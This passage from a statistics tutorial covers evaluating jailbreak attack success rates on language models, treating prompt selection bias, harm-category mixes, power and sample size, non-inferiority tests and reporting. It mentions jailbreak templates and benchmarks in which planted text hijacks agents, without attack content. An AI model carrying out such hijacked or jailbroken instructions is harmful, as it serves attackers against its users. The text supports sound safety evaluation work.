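Templates also create families of prompts. An evaluator who wraps ten requests in each of five jailbreak templates has 50 prompts, but the number of templates may matter more for a claim about jailbreaks in general. Machado and colleagues sent the same 520 AdvBench prompts to seven small open models while switching three components on and off: a system prompt urging caution, an instruction on how to begin the answer, and an attack. They found that even small changes of this kind could significantly alter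 a model's attack success rate. The requests stayed the same throughout, so adding more of them would not have averaged out the effect of the wrapper.

### Keeping the prompts that worked

Evaluators often test many prompts, discard the ones that never succeed, and publish the rest as a set of "effective attacks". Suppose that two models each have a 30% chance of complying with each of 200 prompts. The evaluator runs all the prompts on both models and keeps the 60 that succeeded on the first. On average, 18 of those 60 also succeed on the second. Comparing 60 out of 60 with 18 out of 60 gives a chi-squared statistic of 64.6 and a Cramér's V of 0.73, a very large effect even though the models are equally vulnerable. McNemar's test also gives a false positive, because all 42 disagreements are prompts that succeeded only on the first model.

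The selection guaranteed the first model's 100% by keeping its chance successes and discarding its failures. Collecting fresh answers to the 60 prompts removes this effect, and each model then has about 18 successes.

Fresh answers solve the problem completely only because every prompt in this example has the same chance. If some prompts suit the first model better than others, the filter has also found its real weak spots. Let p be the overall success rate of both models, ρ the share of the variance that comes from the prompts, and r the correlation between the tested model's chances and those of the model that did the selecting. For fresh answers,

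expected success rate on the kept prompts = p + r × ρ × (1 − p)

If the first model selects its own prompts, r is 1. With a ρ of 0.5, its expected rate on the kept prompts is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 65%. If r is 0.8 for the second model, its expected rate is 58%. Both models still have a true rate of 30% over all 200 prompts.

The evaluator could instead use a third model to choose the prompts, so that luck in a tested model's own answers neither helps nor hurts it. But if the third model resembles one of the tested models, perhaps because the same company trained both, the chosen prompts will tend to be ones that work on that model. The table shows the expected successes out of 60 for each tested model, assuming a correlation with the third model of 0.8 for the first and 0.4 for the second.

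| Results used | Every prompt has a 30% chance | Prompts differ (ρ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded answers | 60 and 18 | 60 and 35 |
| Fresh answers, same 60 prompts | 18 and 18 | 39 and 35 |
| Third model selects the prompts | 18 and 18 | 35 and 26 |
| 60 held-out prompts, unfiltered | 18 and 18 | 18 and 18 |

Held-out prompts are ones that played no part in the selection. The 140 discarded prompts are not held out, and they are biased in the first model's favour because all of them failed against it. An evaluator might instead split the 200 prompts at random, use one half to develop attacks and find weak spots, and test both models on the other half without filtering it. This test is smaller and includes many prompts that fail against both models, and its result still describes only the source of those 200 prompts.

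Held-out prompts also lose their value once developers train on them. Beyer and colleagues warn that a model trained to resist prompts from one dataset looks more robust on that dataset and on similar ones. They suggest separate splits for training and evaluation, and regular releases of new held-out prompts. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, NIST announced a programme in July 2026 that withholds its test data from developers for this reason.

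Filtering on results happens in practice. *Jailbroken* (2023), an early study of why safety training fails, built a set of 317 prompts, keeping only those that neither GPT-4 nor Claude v1.3 would answer. GPT-4 was also one of the models under test, so its recorded success rate without an attack was zero by construction. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was also tested, had no such guarantee. If any of GPT-4's refusals were due to chance, an attack's improvement over zero would look too large, though probably not by much, since the study ran its models at temperature 0. However, the researchers did not use these prompts to design their attacks, and did not look at them until they had collected the data.

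*OTTER* (2026), a study of jailbreaks that avoid toxic wording, ran the 520 AdvBench prompts through OpenAI's moderation system and kept the 457 it flagged. The study calls this "not a sampling choice" because it kept every flagged prompt. That is hard to accept, since the study also notes that earlier versions of the filter flagged far fewer prompts, so the set depends on when someone runs the filter. The four models tested were also OpenAI's, and sharing a developer with the filter could matter in a comparison with another company's models.

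### Selecting prompts that separate the models

Some benchmarks deliberately favour prompts on which models disagree. *SSP-Bench* (2026) scores each item by c(1 − c), where c is the share of models that succeed on it. The score is highest when half the models succeed and zero when all agree. *SSP-Bench* gives this criterion more weight than difficulty, diversity or novelty. *Automated Safety Benchmarking* (2026) does something similar for models that also read images, using the answers of a randomly selected group of models. *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025) argues that a benchmark which can't separate models gives inconclusive results.

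Keeping only the prompts on which models disagree makes sense for ranking the models using few prompts, but it exaggerates their differences. In the first table for McNemar's test, A and B disagree on 11 of 50 prompts. If the evaluator keeps only those 11, A's attack success rate rises from 36% to 91% and B's falls from 18% to 9%, so the gap grows from 18 points to 82.

The p-value from McNemar's test stays at 0.012, because the test doesn't use the other 39 prompts anyway. The selection rule also treats A and B alike, so it doesn't favour either one. The selection does distort Pearson's test. Two models with a 30% chance of success on each of 200 prompts disagree on about 84 of them. If the evaluator keeps only those 84 and runs Pearson's test at the 0.05 level, the test gives a false positive about 16% of the time. On these prompts, every success for one model is a failure for the other,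 which makes the gap vary more than the test assumes.

### Choosing the subset after seeing the results

An evaluator can also select on results by hand. In the second table for McNemar's test, 15 attacks succeed only on A and 6 only on B, with a p-value of 0.078. If the evaluator rereads the prompts that succeeded only on B and drops one as ambiguous, the split becomes 15 to 5 and the p-value falls to 0.041. Dropping four in total makes the split 15 to 2 and the p-value 0.002, and still leaves 46 of the 50 prompts.

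Each exclusion might be justified, since many benchmark prompts are harmless or impossible. The bias comes from looking for faults only among the prompts with unwelcome results. If the evaluator had read the 15 prompts that succeeded only on A as critically, they would probably have excluded some of those too.

Statisticians disagree about how far this problem extends. *Frequentist Inference without Repeated Sampling* (2019) quotes Andrew Gelman's view that a valid p-value requires knowing what analyses the researchers would have done if the data had been different. It replies that this is too strong, because it would invalidate p-values even when nobody has misused them. An evaluator who did fix the 50 prompts beforehand should still be able to report a valid p-value, even though a less scrupulous colleague might have changed them. But a reader usually can't tell whether the prompts were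 fixed beforehand, and the definition of a p-value in *4 different meanings of p-value (and how my thinking has changed)* (2023) requires a test statistic specified in advance, and the list of prompts is part of that specification.

Evaluators can address this by writing the exclusion rules before running the models and having someone who sees only the prompts apply them. If a faulty prompt turns up later, they can publish the result with and without it. For A and B, reporting both 0.078 and 0.041 shows readers that the verdict depends on one prompt.

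### Different mixes of harm

Two sets of good prompts may be hard to compare because they cover harms in different proportions. Suppose an evaluator sends one model two sets of 100 prompts, and every prompt is about either fraud or weapons.

| Category | Set 1 | Set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 40 of 80 (50%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| Weapons | 2 of 20 (10%) | 10 of 80 (12.5%) |
| Both | 42 of 100 (42%) | 21 of 100 (21%) |

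Set 2 has the higher rate in both categories, but set 1 looks far more effective in the bottom row, where Pearson's test gives a chi-squared of 10.2 and a p-value of about 0.001. Set 1 comes out ahead there only because 80% of its prompts are about fraud, and this model complies easily with those. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox.

The Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test compares the sets within each category and then combines the evidence. For each category, let n₁ and n₂ be the numbers of prompts in the two sets, s and f the total successes and failures, and N the total number of prompts. If the sets are equally effective within the category, then

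expected successes in set 1 = n₁ × s / N

variance = n₁ × n₂ × s × f / (N² × (N − 1))

The evaluator adds up the observed successes, the expected successes and the variances over the categories and calculates

CMH = (total observed − total expected)² / total variance

which has one degree of freedom. For fraud, set 1 has 40 successes against an expected 80 × 51/100 = 40.8, with a variance of 4.04. For weapons, it has 2 against an expected 2.4, with a variance of 1.71. The totals are 42 observed and 43.2 expected, so the statistic is (−1.2)²/5.75 = 0.25 and the p-value is 0.62. Nothing remains of the apparent difference. With only one category, the formula gives the N−1 test.

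The matching effect size is a weighted average of the risk differences, with weights n₁ × n₂ / N. Both weights are 16, so the average of −5 and −2.5 points is −3.75 points. The 95% interval runs from −18 to +11 points, where negative values mean set 1 succeeds less often.

This problem arises when a developer compares rates on this year's prompt set with rates on last year's, or takes two models' rates from different papers. It can't arise between models that answer the same prompts, because they face the same mix. Mixes can differ greatly between prompt sets. The five sets that *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) examines include Simple Safety Tests, with 100 short and obviously unsafe prompts, and AirBench 2024, with 5,694 prompts in 314 risk categories.

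Stratifying by category doesn't make the prompts equally difficult. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that one category may be like a beginner's test and another like a graduate-level one. The model's rate may therefore be higher for fraud than for weapons because the fraud prompts are easier. The fraud prompts in sets 1 and 2 may also differ in difficulty.

### When the categories disagree

The Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test works best when the difference goes the same way in every category. If one set is more effective for fraud and the other for weapons, the deviations cancel, and the test can miss two large differences.

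Something like this happened in Charles and colleagues' school-themed trials on GPT-4. The PCELD conversations succeeded more often than the SCC ones at high risk (63% against 35%) but less often at medium risk (6% against 18%). All the low-risk trials failed, so they add nothing to the test. The combined statistic is 1.73, with a p-value of 0.19.

An evaluator can test whether the effect differs between the two risk levels by comparing their odds ratios, which are 3.16 for high risk and 0.29 for medium risk. The logarithms of these ratios differ by 2.38, with a standard error of 0.98, which gives a p-value of 0.015. (The Breslow-Day test makes the same comparison for any number of categories.) This p-value is only approximate because there were so few successes at medium risk, but it is low enough that the evaluator should report each risk level separately rather than summarise the comparison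 in one number.

A decision may still require an overall rate, so the evaluator has to choose how to weight the categories. The best weights reflect the use that the rate is supposed to describe. Hirschauer and colleagues explain that when a survey deliberately oversamples some groups, each result should count in proportion to the number of cases it represents. If 10% of the harmful requests a service receives concern fraud and 90% concern weapons, set 1's weighted rate is 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 10% = 14%, and set 2's is 17%. A set with ten prompts in each of 16 categories, like Chu and colleagues', gives every category equal weight, which is unlikely to match any real service.

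A test can show little when categories are small. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) has 155 test cases in 30 categories, about five per category. It ran a subset of 60 cases three times on one agent, and the number of successes varied between runs in 14 of the 30 categories. With about two cases per category, one changed result can change a category's rate by 50 percentage points. *SkillSafetyBench* therefore reports counts with their denominators and advises against ranking the categories.

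### How far rankings depend on the set

The choice of benchmark can determine whether a change appears to make a model safer or less safe. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems. By the end of training, the model gave harmful answers much less often than the original on SORRY-Bench, but more often on part of BeaverTails, another safety benchmark.

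*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) ranked 12 models on four benchmarks for AI agents and measured the agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 if they are all identical. W was 0.10 (p = 0.94). Four random rankings would average 0.25, so there is no sign of agreement. However, the benchmarks test different things. For example, one measures whether agents carry out harmful tasks for their users, and another whether text planted in their data can hijack them. A model can be good at one and bad at the other, so the low agreement doesn't show that any of the four has a poor selection of prompts.

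Rankings seem steadier when the type of attack stays the same and only the selection changes. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025) reselected the attacks for its own benchmark in several ways. One version used three times as many attacks per scenario, and another first removed every attack that had scored above 0.75 on at least one model, which is a severe filter on results. Most of the ranking stayed the same in each version. This is reassuring about the order of the models in that benchmark, but the gaps between models can change a great deal even when their order doesn't, as the gap between A and B did when the test included only the 11 prompts on which they differed.

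## Choosing the number of prompts and reporting the result

The running example uses 50 prompts per model, a number we have not yet justified. The evaluator should choose the number before running any prompts, by picking the smallest gap in success rates that would change a decision and calculating how many prompts they would need to probably detect it.

### From a gap to a number of prompts

Suppose two models have true success rates p₁ and p₂, with a gap of d between them, and each gets its own random draw of n prompts. The standard error of the observed gap is

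SE = √([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n)

At the 0.05 level, the observed gap is significant if it is more than about 1.96 SE from zero. It varies around d, and 80% of the time it is above d − 0.84 SE. The test therefore has 80% power when d − 0.84 SE equals 1.96 SE, which makes d equal to 2.80 standard errors. Solving for n gives

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²

where 7.85 is the square of 2.80 before rounding. For rates of 36% and 18%, this is 7.85 × (0.2304 + 0.1476)/0.0324, or 92 prompts per model.

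| True rates | Prompts per model, 80% power | Prompts per model, 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 36% and 18% | 92 | 123 |
| 24% and 18% | 720 | 964 |
| 10% and 5% | 432 | 578 |
| 2% and 1% | 2,316 | 3,100 |

In three of these rows one model complies twice as often as the other, but the number of prompts needed rises from 92 to 2,316 as the compliance rates fall, so comparing very safe models takes many more prompts.

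With 50 prompts each, an 18-point gap is 2.07 standard errors, barely above the cut-off, and the power is about 54%. An evaluator who intends to test all six pairs of models with Bonferroni's correction needs 142 prompts per model for 80% power, compared with 92 for a single test.

Evaluators should choose the gap in the formula based on the decision the test will inform, not on the observed results. Calculating power from the observed gap adds no information, because the p-value already determines it. Any gap just large enough to produce a p-value below 0.05 gives a calculated power slightly above 50%.

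### Why significant results from weak tests are too large

With 50 prompts per model and rates like these, only observed gaps of about 17 points or more are statistically significant. If the true gap is 18 points, the significant results average about 24 points, because they exclude the evaluations with smaller observed gaps. With 92 prompts, the average falls to about 20.

This exaggeration, known as the winner's curse, is worse when the true gap is small. If the true rates are 28% and 20%, a test with 50 prompts per model detects the difference only about 16% of the time. When the result is significant and in the right direction, the observed gap averages about 21 points, more than two and a half times the true gap.

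If an evaluator reports the gap between A and B only because its p-value was 0.043, the gap will probably be smaller when the test is repeated. Evaluators can avoid most of this bias by reporting every planned comparison, significant or not.

### Shared prompts and repeated answers

If both models answer the same prompts, the calculation depends on how often they disagree. Let D be the share of prompts on which the attack succeeds against only one model. The difference on a single prompt is then 1, 0 or −1 and has a variance of D − d², so

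n = 7.85 × (D − d²) / d²

When A and B disagreed on 11 of 50 prompts, D was 0.22, so the formula gives 46 shared prompts. When they disagreed on 21, D was 0.42 and the formula gives 94, which is no better than using separate prompts. The formula slightly underestimates the number needed when samples are small. In the first case, the exact version of McNemar's test needs about 55 prompts.

Nobody knows D before the evaluation, but earlier results on similar models can provide an estimate. Without such results, it is safer to plan as if the prompts were separate.

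Sampling several answers per prompt also reduces the number of prompts needed. With m answers per prompt and a correlation of ρ between answers to the same prompt, the evaluator multiplies the number needed with one answer each by ρ + (1 − ρ)/m, which can't fall below ρ however many answers are sampled. The table applies this formula to separate prompts and attack success rates of 36% and 18%.

| Answers per prompt | ρ = 0.25 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
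|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92 | 92 | 92 |
| 2 | 58 | 69 | 87 |
| 10 | 30 | 51 | 84 |
| Unlimited | 23 | 46 | 83 |

If the model nearly always gives the same answer to the same prompt, repeating prompts adds almost no information. Even at a ρ of 0.5, an evaluator who collects ten answers per prompt needs 510 answers from each model, compared with 92 if each prompt is asked once. An evaluator with plenty of prompts should therefore ask each one once, unless the claim is only about the tested prompts or the evaluator also wants to study how answers to the same prompt vary.

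Good prompts can be expensive, though. If writing and checking a prompt costs C times as much as collecting and labelling one answer, the cheapest design uses about √(C × (1 − ρ)/ρ) answers per prompt. With C = 20 and ρ = 0.5, that is four or five answers.

Human labels involve a similar trade-off because people disagree about the same answer. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary* (2024) simulates many human raters and two models to study how to divide a budget between rating more items and collecting more ratings per item. It keeps each rating separate because averaging them would hide the disagreement.

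### Planning by number of sources

More prompts don't help much if they come from the same few sources. A source might be a jailbreak template, a request paraphrased many times, or a single author. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested whether earlier results can predict how much precision an evaluation loses when the same number of problems comes from fewer sources. The prediction uses the same design effect as for repeated answers, 1 + (V − 1) × ρ, where V is here the number of problems per source and ρ is the correlation between problems from the same source.

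Qiu first used GSM-Symbolic, a dataset of school mathematics questions with many variants of each generated from a template. A small mathematics model answered every problem 64 times. Qiu then repeatedly drew 100 problems and 16 of the answers to each, and measured how much the score varied between draws.

| Templates × problems per template | Standard deviation of the score | Share of ordinary 95% intervals containing the true score |
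|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% |

All four designs use 100 problems, and the ordinary interval has nearly the same width in each. With ten templates, that interval excludes the true score about half the time.

To test the prediction, Qiu estimated ρ from templates based on 15 of the original questions and applied it to templates based on the other 85. The estimate was 0.74. The simple formula predicted that moving from 100 templates to ten would multiply the standard deviation by 2.77, but the measured factor was 3.52. The gap arose because 100 templates were a large share of those available, which made that design unusually precise. Correcting the formula for this, in the same way as for 50 of AdvBench's 520 prompts, raised the prediction to 3.49. These figures are medians over 20 ways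 of splitting the questions, and single predictions were off by up to 16%.

The second dataset, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 programming tasks from 12 code repositories. Qiu used public results from ten randomly chosen systems to plan evaluations of 119 others on 40 tasks each. For this dataset, ρ was only about 0.04. Taking all 40 tasks from two repositories raised the standard deviation by 25% (the prediction was 27%), so they gave about as much precision as 26 tasks chosen at random. Results from three earlier systems predicted the increase nearly as well as results from ten.

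An evaluator with few sources can multiply the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. With ten templates, this raised coverage on the held-out questions to at least 93%. Resampling whole templates from the evaluation itself reached only 85%, because ten templates are too few to estimate how much templates vary. When the score was the chance of at least one success in 16 answers, the widened interval covered the true value only 76% of the time. Many attack success rates are scored this way, so their intervals should be read with extra caution.

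Qiu's data don't include attacks, and ρ varied considerably between systems even on the same tasks. If jailbreak templates behaved like the mathematics templates, 100 prompts built from ten of them would provide about as much information as 13 independent prompts. Qiu also studied single scores rather than gaps between models. When two models share prompts, the effective sample size depends on how strongly the differences between them cluster by template, and that clustering could be weaker.

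Evaluators should still record where each prompt came from, estimate ρ from evaluations they have already run, and add new sources before adding variants of old ones. A pilot is rarely worth running for a single evaluation. Qiu's pilot needed 2,560 model calls, while one evaluation of 100 problems needed 1,600.

### When the test finds no difference

Attacks succeeded on 9 of 50 prompts against model B and 12 of 50 against model C, with a p-value of 0.46. The 95% interval for C's rate minus B's runs from about −10 to +22 percentage points, so the result doesn't show that the two models are equally safe. C could be much worse than B, and a test with 50 prompts per model would often fail to detect the difference.

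Suppose B is in use and C is its proposed replacement. The developer needs evidence that C is not much worse, so the burden of proof should be on C. A non-inferiority test does this by changing the null hypothesis to "C complies at least δ more often than B", where δ (delta) is a margin fixed in advance. The test statistic is

z = (δ − observed gap) / SE

With a margin of 5 points, z is (5 − 6)/8.1, or −0.12, and the one-sided p-value is 0.55. The evaluator can't reject the null hypothesis, so C fails. The one-sided 95% upper limit for the gap is 19 points, far above the margin, which leads to the same conclusion.

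Suppose each model gets 800 prompts, and attacks succeed 144 times on B (18%) and 148 times on C (18.5%). The standard error of the difference is 1.9 points, z is 2.33 and the p-value is 0.01. The upper limit on the difference is 3.7 points, so C passes.

If the two models have the same true rate p, the number of prompts per model for 80% power at a one-sided level of 0.05 is

n = 6.18 × 2p(1 − p) / δ²

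At an attack success rate of 18%, a margin of 5 percentage points requires 731 prompts per model, and one of 10 points requires 183. Small evaluations therefore can't support claims that two models are equally safe unless the margin is very wide.

A model can also pass a non-inferiority test and still be significantly worse. In the earlier example with 10,000 prompts per model, the success rates of 5% and 6% differed significantly. The upper limit for the gap is 1.5 percentage points, so the second model passes with a margin of 2 points. Both results are correct, and the evaluator should report both.

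### Choosing the margin

Choosing the margin means deciding how much extra harm is acceptable, which can't be determined statistically. One way to set the margin is to convert it into a number of extra harmful answers. If a service receives 100,000 requests like the tested ones each month, a margin of 5 percentage points tolerates almost 5,000 more harmful answers a month. That may be acceptable if the answers are insults, but almost certainly not if they are instructions that could help someone make a weapon.

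The margin should also depend on the current rate. A margin of 5 points would let a model's rate rise from 2% to almost 7%, more than three times as high. When attacks rarely succeed, the evaluator should use a much smaller margin or set a limit on the ratio of the two rates.

If each release only has to be close to the previous one, safety can decline gradually. With a margin of 5 points, five releases in a row could each be 4 points worse than the one before and still pass, for a total decline of 20 points. Also comparing each release with a fixed reference model would expose this decline.

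Poor measurement makes a non-inferiority test easier to pass. Prompts that no model can fulfil pull both rates towards zero, and an inaccurate judge shrinks the gap between them. If the judge reduces a true gap of 5 points to 3, a margin of 5 points should be lowered to 3. The evaluation should also include a model or setting known to be less safe, because if that passes too, the test can't detect reduced safety.

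### Stopping early

Stopping an evaluation early to save money raises the false positive rate if the evaluator tests the results repeatedly and stops as soon as they are significant. Suppose two models are equally safe. An evaluator who tests at the 0.05 level after each fifth of the prompts, and stops at the first significant result, will wrongly find a difference about 14% of the time. With ten tests instead of five, this rises to about 19%. Stopping this way also exaggerates the measured gap in attack success rates, because the evaluation tends to end when chance has made the gap large.

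Adding prompts after a non-significant result also raises the false positive rate. An evaluator who doubles the number of prompts whenever the first test isn't significant, and then tests all of them together, has a false positive rate of about 8%.

Looking at the results early is fine if the plan allows for it. With five equally spaced looks, requiring a p-value below about 0.016 at each keeps the overall false positive rate at 5%. The comparison of A and B, with a p-value of 0.043, would not meet that threshold. Other schemes use very small thresholds at the first looks and one close to 0.05 at the last, which suits evaluators who expect to run all the prompts.

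Some reasons for stopping early are unrelated to the comparison. If a model produces something truly dangerous on the third prompt, the developer should act at once. The evaluator can then report what happened without calculating a p-value as though the evaluation had run to its planned end.

### A report of A against B

A complete report fits in one paragraph. The details about prompts and labelling below are invented, like the counts.

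> The evaluators drew two separate random samples of 50 prompts from a list of 2,000 harmful requests, which a contractor had written to cover the developers' usage policies, and excluded no prompts afterwards. Each model answered each of its prompts once, at its default settings. Two people labelled every answer without knowing which model had written it, and a third resolved their disagreements. Attacks succeeded on 18 of 50 prompts for model A (36%) and 9 of 50 for model B (18%), a risk difference of 18 percentage points (95% Newcombe interval 1 to 34). Pearson's chi-squared test, named in the evaluation plan, gave a statistic of 4.11 with one degree of freedom (p = 0.043, V = 0.20). This was one of six tests between pairs of four models, and its Holm-corrected p-value is 0.21. The evaluators looked at the results only once, after collecting all the answers. The results are some evidence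 that A complies more often than B with requests like those on the list, but they are not conclusive.

The label for every prompt should accompany the paragraph, along with the logged answers where it is safe to release them.

### Questions for a published comparison

Few published comparisons are this complete. A reader can work through these questions in order, because a bad answer to an early one can make the later ones irrelevant.

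1. Is the claim about the listed prompts or about harmful requests in general?
2. Did both models get the same number of attempts, under the same rule for success?
3. Who or what judged the answers, and did anyone check the judge against people separately for each model?
4. How did the evaluators choose the prompts, and did they drop any after seeing results?
5. How many independent prompts and sources are there behind the totals?
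6. Does the test allow for shared prompts and repeated answers?
7. How large and how small could the true gap be? If the paper gives only the counts, the reader can calculate an approximate interval for separate prompts.
8. How many comparisons did the evaluators make, and did they decide in advance when to stop?
9. If the paper claims that two models are equally safe, what margin did it use, and when did anyone choose it?

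### Guidance and software

Official guidance covers only part of this. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft of NIST AI 800-2 in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The draft is mainly about what models can do, though it has a section on analysing and reporting results. Researchers at Princeton quote the draft's statement that many of its practices also apply to other properties, such as robustness, and urge NIST to widen the scope. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened a later draft for comment in November, on how much help AI gives its users.

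In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guidance document, *Best Practice*, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The network consists of public bodies from nine countries and the European Union. *Best Practice* advises evaluators to use power analysis where possible, run several trials per item, check model judges against human labels and report standard errors or intervals. It still refers readers to the draft of AI 800-2. Its advice is also good for attack success rates, but the document explicitly excludes red-team testing, including automated tests of refusals, and does not cover the interpretation of results.

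One of its suggestions is poorly suited to small attack evaluations. To keep tuning separate from testing, it proposes using 70% to 80% of the items to adjust prompts and settings and the other 20% to 30% for the final evaluation. An evaluator who developed attacks this way would need between 307 and 460 prompts in total to have 92 left for the final test. The document calls these percentages a rule of thumb, and evaluators would do better to set the size of the final test first.

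Among developers, OpenAI gives intervals for some results in its system cards, but they reflect only repeated attempts at the same problems.

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a free Python library that does the arithmetic from a table with one row per item and model. It calculates Wilson intervals, runs paired and unpaired tests, applies Holm's or the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, resamples whole clusters and estimates the number of items needed. As a demonstration, Chandrahas compared nine language models on MMLU, a test with 14,042 questions. Even with that many questions, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, each between 0.8 and 1.3 points, were not significant after Holm's correction for all 36 pairs.

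The choice of function still matters. For models with separate prompts, evalci's permutation test shuffles the labels between the models. For yes-or-no results this amounts to Fisher's exact test, so it would give a p-value of about 0.07 for A against B, not 0.043. The intervals for differences come from the bootstrap, which gives an interval of zero width when neither model has any successes. Chandrahas warns that the setting for correlated models in the power calculation is only a rough guide, and that the library can't correct for scores collected under different conditions. evalci also has no non-inferiority test, so an evaluator who wants to show that C is not much worse than B has to calculate one separately.
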